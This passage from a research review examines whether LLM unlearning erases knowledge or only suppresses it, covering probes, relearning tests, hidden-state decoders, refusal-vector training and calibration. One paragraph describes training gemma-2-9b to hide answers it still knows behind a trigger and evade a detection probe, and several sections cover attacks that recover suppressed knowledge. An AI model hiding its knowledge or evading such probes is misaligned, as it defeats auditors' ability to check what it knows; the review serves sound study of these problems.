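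| gemma-2-9b | RMU, cybersecurity only | Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | Biology | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | Biology | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | Biology | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | Biology | 0.91 | 0.51 |

In the first row, recognition fell to 0.39, close to the baseline of 0.35. Dingeto concludes that the probe can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. But the 95% interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.30 to 0.49, and at the upper end the model would have kept more than a quarter of its original lead over the baseline. A stricter analysis, which corrects for choosing the best layer, gave 0.300 against a baseline of 0.339, and a control reading of 0.751 showed that the probe still worked.

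Unlearning cybersecurity alone lowered recognition on cybersecurity questions to 0.34, below their baseline of 0.42. Recognition on biology and chemistry questions fell substantially but was still readable from the activations, so Dingeto calls the effect domain-specific. If the baselines for those subjects were about 0.35, biology's lead over its baseline shrank by about two fifths and chemistry's by about three fifths. Cybersecurity and biology share few facts, so the damage probably comes from something the questions have in common, such as their format or technical style. This result comes from one run on one model. The public Qwen and Zephyr checkpoints can't be used to test the pattern, because Dingeto found that they had forgotten too much outside the target subject.

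A reading at the baseline can mean either that unlearning erased the knowledge or that the model never had it. A developer who still has the original checkpoint can test it to rule out the second possibility, but an outside auditor with only the unlearned model can't.

A developer can also train a model to evade the probe. Dingeto trained gemma-2-9b to hide its answers while pushing the gap between the right option and its decoys towards zero. Recognition fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, although the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when the trigger was present. A nonlinear probe found nothing either. Dingeto therefore limits the method to models that nobody has trained to evade it. Some unlearning methods may unintentionally resemble this training, since RMU also works by changing the activations that a probe reads.

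### Testing the tests on models whose contents are known

A probe may miss facts that a model still holds. Kaleem checked for this with the invented people and birthplaces described earlier, by building models that certainly still held the facts. These were the frozen-layer models, in which NPO could change only the last layer or roughly the last quarter of the layers. Their answers were hard to tell from those of the retrained reference, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 (0.5 is chance), even when the questions were reworded.

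Kaleem then applied three internal tests. A linear probe, fitted without prompts about the person being tested, predicted which of the 12 cities that person was born in from the activations at the end of the prompt. The logit lens applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activations of earlier layers, as if the network ended there.

The relearning test fine-tuned the model on the birthplaces of 24 forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other 24. Birthplaces are arbitrary, so the second group's can't be worked out from the first's, and a large gain suggests that the model still held those facts in some form. As a control, the model was also fine-tuned on people it had never learned about.

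The table gives AUROCs against the retrained reference for Qwen3-0.6B. The relearning figures in the first row cover both Qwen3 and GPT-2.

| Model | Probe, last layer | Logit lens, middle layers | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layers frozen | 0.83–0.88 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO on the whole model | 0.57–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Two further references | 0.46–0.55 | 0.46–0.55 | Not run |

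All three tests detected the facts in the frozen-layer models, so they can find suppressed knowledge. But their results differed for the ordinary unlearned models. The probe placed both NPO and RMU at or near the level of a reference model that had never learned the facts. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthplaces was 10% for both RMU and the reference. Yet the RMU model relearned the facts much faster than the reference did, and Kaleem concludes that chance-level probe accuracy isn't enough to certify removal.

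The evidence for relearning is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people in each group, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.06, so the NPO scores of 0.58 to 0.61 on Qwen3 are only one to two standard errors above 0.5. All three of those runs and both NPO runs on GPT-2 (0.69 and 0.61) scored above 0.5, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one reference model, so it is unknown how much the results vary between references.

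Kaleem also rescales the gain so that the reference scores 0 and the original model scores 1. RMU scores 3.2 on this scale, but that number means little, presumably because the original model already answers every question correctly and so has no room to improve.

Kaleem also rejects a simpler test that measures how far the activations move. It counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the activations for forgotten people move at least 1.5 times as far as those for strangers. On GPT-2, LEACE, a mathematical procedure that removes all linear information about a chosen concept, failed the test at every layer, although the probe's accuracy after LEACE was zero. On Qwen3, a model passed even though its lower 27 layers hadn't changed. Activations may also move and still contain the information.

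### Training a decoder to read the hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use a more powerful probe in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (the paper by Wei and colleagues on related facts has the same main title). They first argue that a model can keep a fact in its last activations without showing it. The output matrix turns those activations into logits, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If moving the activations along some direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change, so a model could store an answer along $v$ without affecting what it writes.

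They make this precise with two bounds. Let $\mu$ be the average position along $v$ for each possible answer, $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise along $v$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change in any logit, per unit moved along $v$, once the shared shift is removed. $N(\mu)$ measures the spread of $\mu$ and equals its variance if $\mu$ is normally distributed. The information about the answer, in nats, then satisfies

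$$I_{hidden} \geq \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I_{output} \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

If $\mu$ is normal with variance 4, $\tau^2$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the activations carry at least 0.80 nats of information about the answer, and the output carries at most 0.04. The bound for the activations assumes that answers vary continuously, so it doesn't strictly apply to a choice among four genres, but the cancellation works there too. The theorem shows that a model can hide facts in this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether unlearned models do.

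Reisizadeh and colleagues gave every layer its own copy of the model's output matrix. They trained each copy to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, using 80% of the forget-set questions, then used it to generate free-text answers to the other 20%. On TOFU, for nearly every unlearning method, the answers generated from the hidden layers of a small Llama model contained more of the forgotten information than the unlearned model's own answers.

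In one example from a set of news articles, a model unlearned with NPO was asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. It answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the right answer, 2005.

On WMDP's biology questions, trained decoders recovered more from Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU than after unlearning with SimNPO or NPO, even though earlier linear probes had found little in the RMU model's layers. The RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO.

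The study has no retrained reference model, which weakens the result. Each decoder has more than 100 million parameters and trains on the forget set. A random split would leave about 16 of each TOFU author's 20 questions in the training data, and an answer about an author's latest novel may mention her genre. So some of what the decoder "recovers" could be facts it has just learned. Running the same procedure on a model that never saw the forgotten authors would show how much. Kaleem's probes avoid the problem by keeping all prompts about the person being tested out of the fitting data.

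Their relearning results fit Kaleem's. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of TOFU's forget set, the RMU model's score on forgotten answers rose from 17.4 to 26.4, close to the original model's 26.7. The NPO model's score rose only from 18.6 to 20.4.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model with NPO plus a penalty on anything their decoders could read. Its score before relearning was lower than plain NPO's, at 13.0, but relearning raised both to 20.4. On the news articles, the penalised model resisted relearning better than plain NPO.

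### How scattered the activations are

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, don't look for any particular answer. They measure how consistently a model responds to a subject's name. For each question $q_i$ they write $K$ versions $a_i^{(k)}$ with the name replaced, and subtract the average activations for these from the activations for the original:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\left(a_i^{(k)}\right)$$

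The subtraction removes what the versions share, such as grammar, and leaves what the name contributes. The differences are then sorted into ten batches, and each batch's average is scaled to length 1 to give a direction. The main measure of fragmentation is the mean squared distance between these ten directions. It equals $2 - 2\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between two directions, so it is 0.2 when the directions are well aligned with $\bar{c} = 0.9$ and about 2 when they are unrelated.

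Peleg and colleagues expected known subjects to give aligned directions and unknown subjects to give scattered ones. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors in ten models that had never learned about those authors. Fragmentation was higher for the TOFU questions in every model, by 1.2 on average.

Part of this very large gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. The Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world with a few recurring names, while 100 TOFU questions cover at least five unrelated people. Replacing the same few names repeatedly should produce similar differences whether or not the model knows anything about them. Star Wars, a second known subject, has the same advantage. A fairer comparison would use 100 questions about a single invented person.

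After unlearning, the measure often didn't match the models' answers. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B removed all overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones but left fragmentation almost unchanged from the original model. RMU disturbed the activations more but didn't erase the pattern. Peleg and colleagues describe this as suppression.

They also tested whether fragmentation predicts how easily an attacker can recover the knowledge, using 44 or 45 unlearned models. Attackers who put worked examples in the prompt recovered less from more fragmented models (a correlation of −0.51). But by two other measures of scatter, more scattered models were easier to attack by adding an optimised string of characters to the prompt (+0.45) and by steering activations directly (+0.48).

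Peleg and colleagues suggest that answering from worked examples requires one coherent direction, whereas the other attacks benefit from having more directions to exploit, but they haven't tested this explanation. The differences in the worked-example results were also small, because that attack recovered almost nothing on average. A developer can't treat a high fragmentation score as a sign of safety without knowing which attack to expect.

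### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares the verdicts on RMU.

| Test | What it reads | Layer | Baseline | Verdict on RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition direction | Which option scores highest | Chosen by cross-validation | Questions the model can't answer | Gone on two models, partly readable on a third |
| Linear probe | The answer, with one fixed classifier | Three quarters of the way up, and last | Model never taught the facts | Gone |
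| Relearning | Accuracy gained by fine-tuning | Whole model | Model never taught the facts | Still there |
| Trained decoder | Free-text answers | Every layer | The unlearned model's own output | Still there |
| Fragmentation | Agreement among name effects | Layer with the most compact activations | The original model | Disturbed, not erased |

Linear tests find only information that the same direction or classifier can read on every question. They can also mislead when accuracy falls below chance. Rupa (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied a probe that detects whether a model has memorised a passage, and suppressed the signal until the probe did worse than chance, but memorised and unmemorised passages were still separable. A probe that is wrong 80% of the time on a two-way choice is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because an auditor can reverse its answers.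 Anyone who reported only the raw accuracy would wrongly conclude that the signal had been erased.

The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement about RMU. In Kaleem's Qwen3 experiment, RMU changed only parts of layers 18 to 20 out of 28, counting from 0, so the activations below those layers were the same as in the original model, as they were in the frozen-layer models. The two linear probes were applied above the edit, at layers 21 and 27. The logit lens, applied to the middle layers, still showed a partial trace, and fine-tuning could use the whole network. For RMU, the probes' finding that the facts are gone may therefore mean only that the facts don't get past the edited layers.

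Dingeto's results also depend on the layer probed. When gemma-2-9b hid its answers, recognition was near the baseline in the early layers, peaked at 0.85 in layer 24, and returned towards the baseline near the output. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have concluded that the model didn't know the answers it was hiding.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, show that it matters where a model is edited as well as where it is tested. They changed which sport three models associated with certain athletes. They fitted probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport, and used the layers where accuracy rose quickly to locate where the model looks up the fact. Editing only those layers changed what probes could read and made relearning slower. Editing the parts with the most effect on the output worked less well, because those parts mostly carry a fact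 to the output after other layers have looked it up.

Baselines matter most when the test itself involves training. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare a decoder trained on the forgotten answers with a model trained to suppress them, so the decoder would probably do better even if no facts were left. Using a model that was never taught the facts as a reference would remove that advantage. Using unknown questions, as Dingeto does, takes less work, but those questions may be harder than the forgotten ones as well as less familiar.

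Errors in running the model can also look like forgetting. Kaleem found that adding padding tokens in front of a prompt shifted the positions GPT-2 assigned to the prompt's tokens. One birthplace the model had learned got a probability of about 2% with padding (log-probability −3.94) and 99.9% without it (−0.0012). In an earlier version of the analysis, this error had cut accuracy to between 33% and 38% on facts the model could otherwise recall perfectly.

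A linear probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge, but if a test detects more of that knowledge than it does in a model that was never taught it, that is strong evidence that some remains.

### Is there an internal signal for "I know this"?

Self-knowledge requires an internal state that differs between questions the model can answer and those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a candidate for such a state in models that had not undergone unlearning.

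They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature $j$ they computed

$$s_j = f_j^{known} - f_j^{unknown}$$

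where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 95% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.90. They then looked for features that scored well on all four types of name.

"Do I Know This Entity?" found some features that are active on entities a model recognises and others that are active on entities it doesn't. One feature is active on names like Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separated the two groups appeared from around layer 9 onwards. The pattern also held on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

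These features influence whether a model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from its parameters made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete led it to invent details. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features were found in the models before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal for declining to answer.

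This suggests a mechanism for the failures in the previous section. A model that has lost its facts about Stephen King may fabricate an answer if the "known" feature stays active on his name. If unlearning switches on the "unknown" feature instead, the model may decline to answer without any refusal training. This may have happened in Sun and colleagues' model, though nobody has examined these features in that model.

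Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, come closest to a direct test. They examined these features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B after the models had unlearned real people from the RWKU benchmark. They report that gradient ascent and NPO, which suppress outputs, left the internal representation of the forgotten person largely intact and didn't reliably make it resemble that of an unknown person. This suggests that losing the ability to answer doesn't by itself change a model's internal signal of knowing.

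Their own method changes the signal deliberately. They take the model's response to an invented name as a stand-in for how a retrained model would respond to the forgotten one. "Who is Harry Potter?" should produce the activations that "Who is Jaime Vasquez?" did in the original model. With $z_j$ for the input to feature $j$ at the last token of the person's name, $S_k$ and $S_u$ for the "known" and "unknown" features, and $c$ for a margin, the loss at each layer is

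$$L = \sum_{j \in S_k}\max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in S_u}\max(c - z_j,\, 0)$$

With $c = 1$, a "known" feature at 3 adds 4 to the loss and stops adding to it once it falls to −1. An "unknown" feature adds to the loss until it rises to 1. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower bound, so training can stop before the model collapses.

Yamashita and colleagues report that unlearning aligned the forgotten person's features with those of unknown people and reduced recall without much damage to other knowledge. The alignment is unsurprising because the loss trains those features directly. Their accuracy measure can't distinguish "I don't know" from a fabricated biography, so a separate test is needed to show whether the model admits ignorance more often, which is what matters for self-knowledge.

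Like probes fitted before unlearning, sparse autoencoders trained on the original model may not describe the unlearned model's activations well. A "known" feature could stop activating after unlearning for that reason alone. Measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the unlearned model's activations would show whether its features can still be trusted.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that unlearning can suppress a model's answers about a person while the model still recognises them. The researchers looked for activation patterns specific to a person the model was meant to forget. Of the methods they compared, only their own, which targets those patterns, suppressed the answers, weakened the patterns and preserved the model's other abilities.

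*ShadowBench* (2026) shows the same separation in a model's written reasoning. After one pass of training to forget Elon Musk, the model's answers overlapped far less with the correct ones, but it still named him in its reasoning nearly every time. On 50 association questions that the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 63% when it was told not to mention his name while reasoning. Some of that drop may come from choosing only questions it had got right, or from the instruction distracting the model. Forbidding an unrelated name would have tested for distraction.

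### Signals that don't depend on a name

Features that detect known names don't help with most WMDP questions, which ask about techniques and mechanisms. A P(IK) classifier, which estimates whether a model can answer a question, can be used on any subject. No published study appears to have fitted one before unlearning and then tested it on the unlearned model.

Dingeto's related measure for free text is the highest recognition score among a model's own sampled answers. On trivia questions, it distinguished between answers a model was hiding and answers the model didn't know, with an AUROC of 0.776. Dingeto didn't report it for unlearned models.

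It would be useful to compare the change in such a signal with the change in accuracy. Suppose accuracy on the forgotten questions falls from 90% to 20%, while a calibrated signal falls only from 0.88 to 0.78. The model would still treat most of these questions as ones it can answer. If the signal also falls by 10 points on retained questions that the model still answers correctly, even that small drop reflects general damage. P(IK) might fall this little if it mostly tracks question difficulty.

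Even a signal that updated fully wouldn't guarantee an honest report. Lindsey also requires that a model's description of its state come from an internal representation of that state, and not simply be the state put into words. A model that says "I don't know" because no answer stands out would fail this condition, while one that declines because an "unknown" feature is active comes closer to meeting it. Ferrando and colleagues' steering results show that such a feature can affect what a chat model says, but they caution that it may be specific to recalling facts about named things and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

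## Can confidence and self-knowledge be repaired after unlearning?

Existing methods repair parts of the damage. Rescaling a model's probabilities can correct overconfidence that is similar across questions. Further training can make a model decline most questions about the forgotten subject, though it refuses less often as the user keeps asking. Some methods also bring a model's probabilities closer to those of a model retrained without the forgotten data, but mainly for the wordings used in training.

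No published study appears to have refitted a temperature or a confidence probe on a language model after unlearning, so the evidence for those two repairs comes from models that have not undergone unlearning.

### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a $T$ below 1 concentrates it. Researchers usually choose the value that gives the right answers the highest average log-probability on a set of labelled questions. A few hundred questions are enough, because there is only one number to fit. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* used 400 per model. However, the improvement described earlier, from an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B, was for the model before unlearning.

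Its other results suggest that unlearning changed the models' confidence. The paper scores forgetting by how much confidence falls along the chains of facts that lead to a target, using the model's confidence in the least certain fact of each chain. When Qwen unlearned only the targets with LoRA, three of the five methods had negative scores, meaning that confidence rose. Gradient difference had the lowest score, −0.643, which is an average rise of about 64% in confidence in the least certain facts. The model still answered those facts correctly, so the rise may be harmless, but a temperature fitted before unlearning may no longer suit the model.

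Refitting the temperature after unlearning would help only if the model were overconfident on all subjects or underconfident on all of them. Suppose an unlearned model answers 100 questions close to the forgotten subject with 90% confidence and gets 63 right, then answers 100 distant questions with 60% confidence and gets 87 right. Raising the temperature would reduce its overconfidence on the close questions but make it even more underconfident on the distant ones.

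| $T$ | Confidence on close questions (63% right) | Confidence on distant questions (87% right) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 87% | 0.183 |
| 1 (no scaling) | 90% | 60% | 0.270 |
| 1.34 | 80% | 51% | 0.265 |
| 2 | 63% | 41% | 0.230 |

The usual fitting procedure would choose $T = 1.34$, which barely improves ECE. The best ECE in the table comes from $T = 0.5$, which makes the model almost certain of the close answers, although 37% of them are wrong. A separate temperature for each group would fix both, but the developer would need to know which group a new question belongs to.

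The model is also more confident in the close answers at every temperature, even though they are wrong more often. Temperature scaling can't reverse this because it multiplies all the gaps between logits by the same factor. For the same reason, it doesn't change the top answer or the accuracy. It doesn't fix over-suppression either. In the twelve-city example, $T = 2$ would raise the true city's probability only from 0.003% to 0.17%, and that city would still come last.

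Temperature scaling can also produce a low ECE by making confidence uninformative. Shukla and Modi's gradient ascent model got 23.5% of the retained questions right after forgetting twenty authors. Its refitted temperature would be very large, giving each option a probability of about 25% and bringing ECE to about 0.02.

Guarantees that hold only on average can also fail on the questions closest to the forgotten subject. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a method that controls a model's answers as it runs, without changing its parameters. The method uses a small labelled dataset to choose a threshold that should keep errors below a target rate. In the paper's tests, the guarantee held at close to the target frequency or above it, and unlearning errors fell by up to 93% compared with earlier methods. But a 90% guarantee over 1,000 questions could be met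 with 98% success on 900 ordinary questions and 18% on the 100 closest to the forgotten subject.

### Refitting a confidence probe

A knowledge probe can use much more information than a temperature, because it reads thousands of activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a linear probe at each layer, once before the model solves a problem and once after, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The probe fitted before the answer is more useful for self-knowledge, since it could warn a user that the model no longer knows the subject. In that study, linear probes consistently outperformed nonlinear ones.

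Refitting the probe would take little work. The unlearned model would answer a set of questions, and researchers would mark the answers and train the probe on them. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that 10 sampled answers per question gave nearly the same Brier score as 100. For 1,000 questions, that would mean 10,000 answers instead of 100,000.

The refit is necessary because unlearning can change the activations that a probe reads. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) faces the same problem, because it fits probes that detect when a confident answer is wrong and then adjusts the model. It makes these adjustments only in layers above the probe, so the probe still reads the kind of activations it was trained on.

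A refitted probe might learn only to recognise the forgotten subject. Suppose the unlearned model gets 5 of 100 forgotten questions right and 80 of 100 retained ones. A probe that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.88, although it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones among the retained questions. To detect this problem, researchers would have to report AUROC separately for the forgotten, related and retained questions.

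The probe might also detect damage that doesn't affect the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models on chains of arithmetic steps in which some of the context was corrupted. Their probes detected the corruption with near-perfect accuracy but didn't predict whether the final answer was right. When they used the probes to trigger a correction, asking the model again spoiled about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones. Generating several continuations and picking one worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and spoiled none, but that is too few to mean much.

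Even a good probe doesn't change the model's own behaviour. A developer could use the probe's estimate to add a warning or block an answer, but the model would still write a confident biography of someone it had forgotten.

### ReVa: training towards a refusal state

Gu and colleagues tried to change the behaviour itself. Their method, refusal-vector alignment (ReVa), has four steps:

1. They start with a model that has already unlearned WMDP's biology material with RMU.
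2. They give it 20 questions that it should decline. One asks how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. The prompt also tells the model to admit uncertainty and never make anything up.
3. They record the activations of all 32 layers at the last token before the answer and average them over the 20 questions. The average for a given layer is the refusal vector $r$.
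4. They train the model so that its activations on the forget set move towards a scaled copy of $r$ at a chosen layer.

The forget loss is

$$L_{ReVa} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,r\right\|^2$$

with $c = 0.8$ and an average over the tokens of each text. This is RMU's loss with the refusal vector in place of the random one. A heavily weighted retain term protects ordinary text. Training takes at most 150 steps and about six minutes on two GPUs, compared with three and a half hours for fine-tuning on refusals. Of the four layers they tried, layer 18 worked best.

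The table compares ReVa with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B. BLUR is the variant of RMU mentioned earlier.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Chose "I don't know" among five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 19.26% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 7.18% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 9.20% |

ReVa's first-round refusal rate is about the same as that of refusal training, but the model maintains three quarters of its refusals after a follow-up question, compared with about two fifths for refusal training. ReVa also does little harm to the model's other knowledge. The model answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning, and its MMLU score fell by less than one point.

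The refusals still wear off. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, the refusal rate fell by about a fifth each round, from 63.98% in the first to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49% in the fifth. If the trend continued, the model would refuse fewer than one question in ten by the tenth round.

### Self-knowledge or a learned trigger?

ReVa's refusals are mostly accurate. The model got 30.56% of WMDP's biology questions right, which suggests that it has the knowledge to answer about 7% of them and guesses the rest. But an accurate refusal may not be based on a lack of knowledge, because the model may only have learned to refuse biology questions of this kind.

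There is some evidence for self-knowledge. The forget set consists of biology papers and contains no refusals, so the model can't have learned to link particular questions with a stock phrase. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied ReVa to the original model, it refused only 2.43% of the questions. They conclude that ReVa works only after the knowledge has been removed, as one would expect if refusing depended on not knowing. However, this model still answered 64.73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.70% for the original, so the training may not have changed how it processes biology.

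The method's design favours the trigger explanation. The loss pulls every text in the forget set towards the same vector, whether or not the model could answer questions about it. The vector is an average rather than a difference between declined and answered questions, so it also contains whatever the 20 prompts have in common, including the instruction to admit uncertainty. Also, nobody could answer a question about John Smith's neurons, whereas the forgotten questions have ordinary answers that the model once knew.

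The multiple-choice results also count against self-knowledge. A model that could tell it had lost a fact should be able to choose "I don't know" from a list, not only write it. ReVa's model chose it on 7.18% of questions in the main results. A second table in the same paper gives 3.18% for what appears to be the same model, so one of the figures may be a typo. In that table, the model chose an irrelevant sentence in the same position 3.50% of the time. If 3.18% is correct, the wording of the option made little difference.

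ReVa therefore seems to have taught the model to start its answers on this subject with a refusal, and to keep refusing more reliably than it did with earlier methods. Two tests would help confirm this. If the subject triggers the refusal, the model should also refuse ordinary biology questions that it can still answer, and it should keep refusing when the prompt contains the answer.

### Steering towards the retrained reference

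A third approach tries to give the model the probabilities it would have had if it had never seen the forget set. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested this on nine open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They continued each model's pretraining on eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. For comparison, they trained a reference model in the same way but without the four facts to be forgotten. Five random seeds per model gave 45 test cases.

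They call methods that aim for an earlier state restoration. One of them, KL reversion, trains the model to match two others. Writing $d$ for the distance between two sets of probabilities, $\pi_{base}$ for the model before it learned any of the eight facts, and $\pi_{ref}$ for the model that had learned them all, the loss is

$$L_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[d(\pi_\theta, \pi_{base})\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[d(\pi_\theta, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

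Another method, task-vector negation, works directly on the parameters. It trains a copy of the base model on the forgotten facts alone, measures how the parameters changed, and subtracts a multiple $c$ of that change:

$$\theta = \theta_{ref} - c\,(\theta_F - \theta_{base})$$

Yang and Yeung compared these restoring methods with gradient ascent and NPO, which suppress answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unlearned model and the reference was about 2 to 4 nats for the restoring methods and 5 to 7 for the suppressing ones, even after a search over 32 settings. On TOFU, with the small model Phi-1.5, it was about 0.1 for the restoring methods and 0.7 to 1.2 for the suppressing ones. The suppressing methods also made the models far more confident in the retained facts than the reference was.

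By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two models give to any answer differ by at most $\sqrt{KL/2}$, so these distances limit how far the models' confidence can differ. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is 22 percentage points on average. At 0.7 it is 59 points, and at 2 or more there is no limit. Restoration on TOFU therefore guarantees confidence roughly equal to the reference's, while in the experiment with invented facts neither group of methods came close enough to the reference to guarantee anything. Yang and Yeung don't report ECE for any of these models.

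Their distances are also too favourable, because they cover only the wordings used in training. When Yang and Yeung rephrased the questions, models that looked adequate by the usual measure had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, so they gave the forgotten answer a probability about 17 times too high. Kaleem measured the opposite error, over-suppression. A single model could make both, giving the forgotten answer too little probability in one wording and too much in another.

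Between 77% and 87% of the models produced by KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO failed a test on reworded questions because they still held the facts they were meant to forget. Models unlearned with task-vector negation forgot those facts across wordings, but the method damaged the facts they were meant to keep.

The reference model itself varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained it several times, the loss on individual facts differed between runs by up to 0.93 nats in 90% of cases (median over five model families). That is a factor of about 2.5 in probability, and for one family the factor was 18. An unlearned model can't match the reference more closely than two references match each other.

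Restoration also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. Such a copy exists for TOFU and for models that a company fine-tuned on its customers' data. For facts that a model picked up throughout pretraining, no earlier checkpoint lacks them but is otherwise as capable. A perfectly restored model would also have the earlier copy's tendency to invent answers.

Other losses try to avoid overshooting without an earlier copy. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, multiply each gradient ascent step by a weight that depends on the current probability $\pi$ of the forgotten token:

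$$w = \frac{\beta\,\pi^\beta}{\pi^\beta + (1-\pi)^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the weight is 1.98 at a probability of 90%, 1 at 50%, and 0.016 at one in twelve. In Kaleem's experiment, NPO still had 88% of its full strength at one in twelve, so this loss should over-suppress much less. Yang and colleagues call it self-calibrated, but they measured accuracy, not confidence. Without any retain data, the loss reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.70% to 28.36% on WMDP biology and from 58.10% to 51.37% on MMLU.

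The "margin calibration" in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* is a second stage of training with a different purpose, which is to make an already unlearned model harder to retrain on the forgotten facts. Averaged over 14 methods, a score for how much a relearning attack recovers fell from 0.414 to 0.179, or to 0.202 when the original model was used as the reference.

### Certifying a repair without a reference

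Most developers can't afford to retrain a reference model, so Yang and Yeung also asked whether they could recognise good unlearning without one. Their main test uses 16 other invented facts that no model ever learned. For each fact, they measure how much the unlearned model's loss differs from the base model's. If this difference is significantly lower for the forgotten facts than for the 16 never-learned ones, the model has retained something about the forgotten facts and fails the test.

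The test can reject a model only if there are enough comparison facts. With $m$ forgotten and $n$ comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. With four of each, that is 1 in 70, which can never meet the threshold of 1 in 400 for 20 candidate models. With four forgotten and 16 comparison facts, the smallest p-value is 1 in 4,845. This version of the test rejected the model that knew all the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

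Passing doesn't establish that a model resembles the reference, so Yang and Yeung added fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on how far the model drifted after relearning the forgotten ones. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models met all the conditions, and the reference met them in 1 of 45 cases. Even the model that had learned every fact exceeded the limit on damage to the retained facts in 41 cases, so the low pass rate was due more to the limits than to the unlearning methods.

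They then set limits relative to the reference's results and the noise between retraining runs. Under these limits, 38 of 820 unlearned models passed, spread over 15 cases. Of the 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest and the limits were therefore loosest. When the strictest family's limit was applied to every family, only four passed. This version also requires the reference, which a developer without one was trying to avoid needing.

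On TOFU, the test without a reference rejected every unlearned model. The retrained reference's loss on the forgotten authors was about 0.5 to 2 nats, because it had learned from the other authors what typical answers look like. Its loss on entirely new questions would probably be closer to the 8 nats of the comparison facts. Unlearned models therefore appeared to remember the authors when they were only guessing well. Yang and Yeung prove that no selection method of this kind can work when a model can infer the forgotten facts from the retained data.

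They do offer a way to recognise such cases in advance. They measure the base model's loss on the forgotten facts with the retained evidence in its prompt, then subtract the loss of the model that learned those facts. A small difference means the facts can be inferred. Across 25 controlled cases, ranking by this estimate gave almost the same order as ranking by the true gap (a rank correlation of 0.97).

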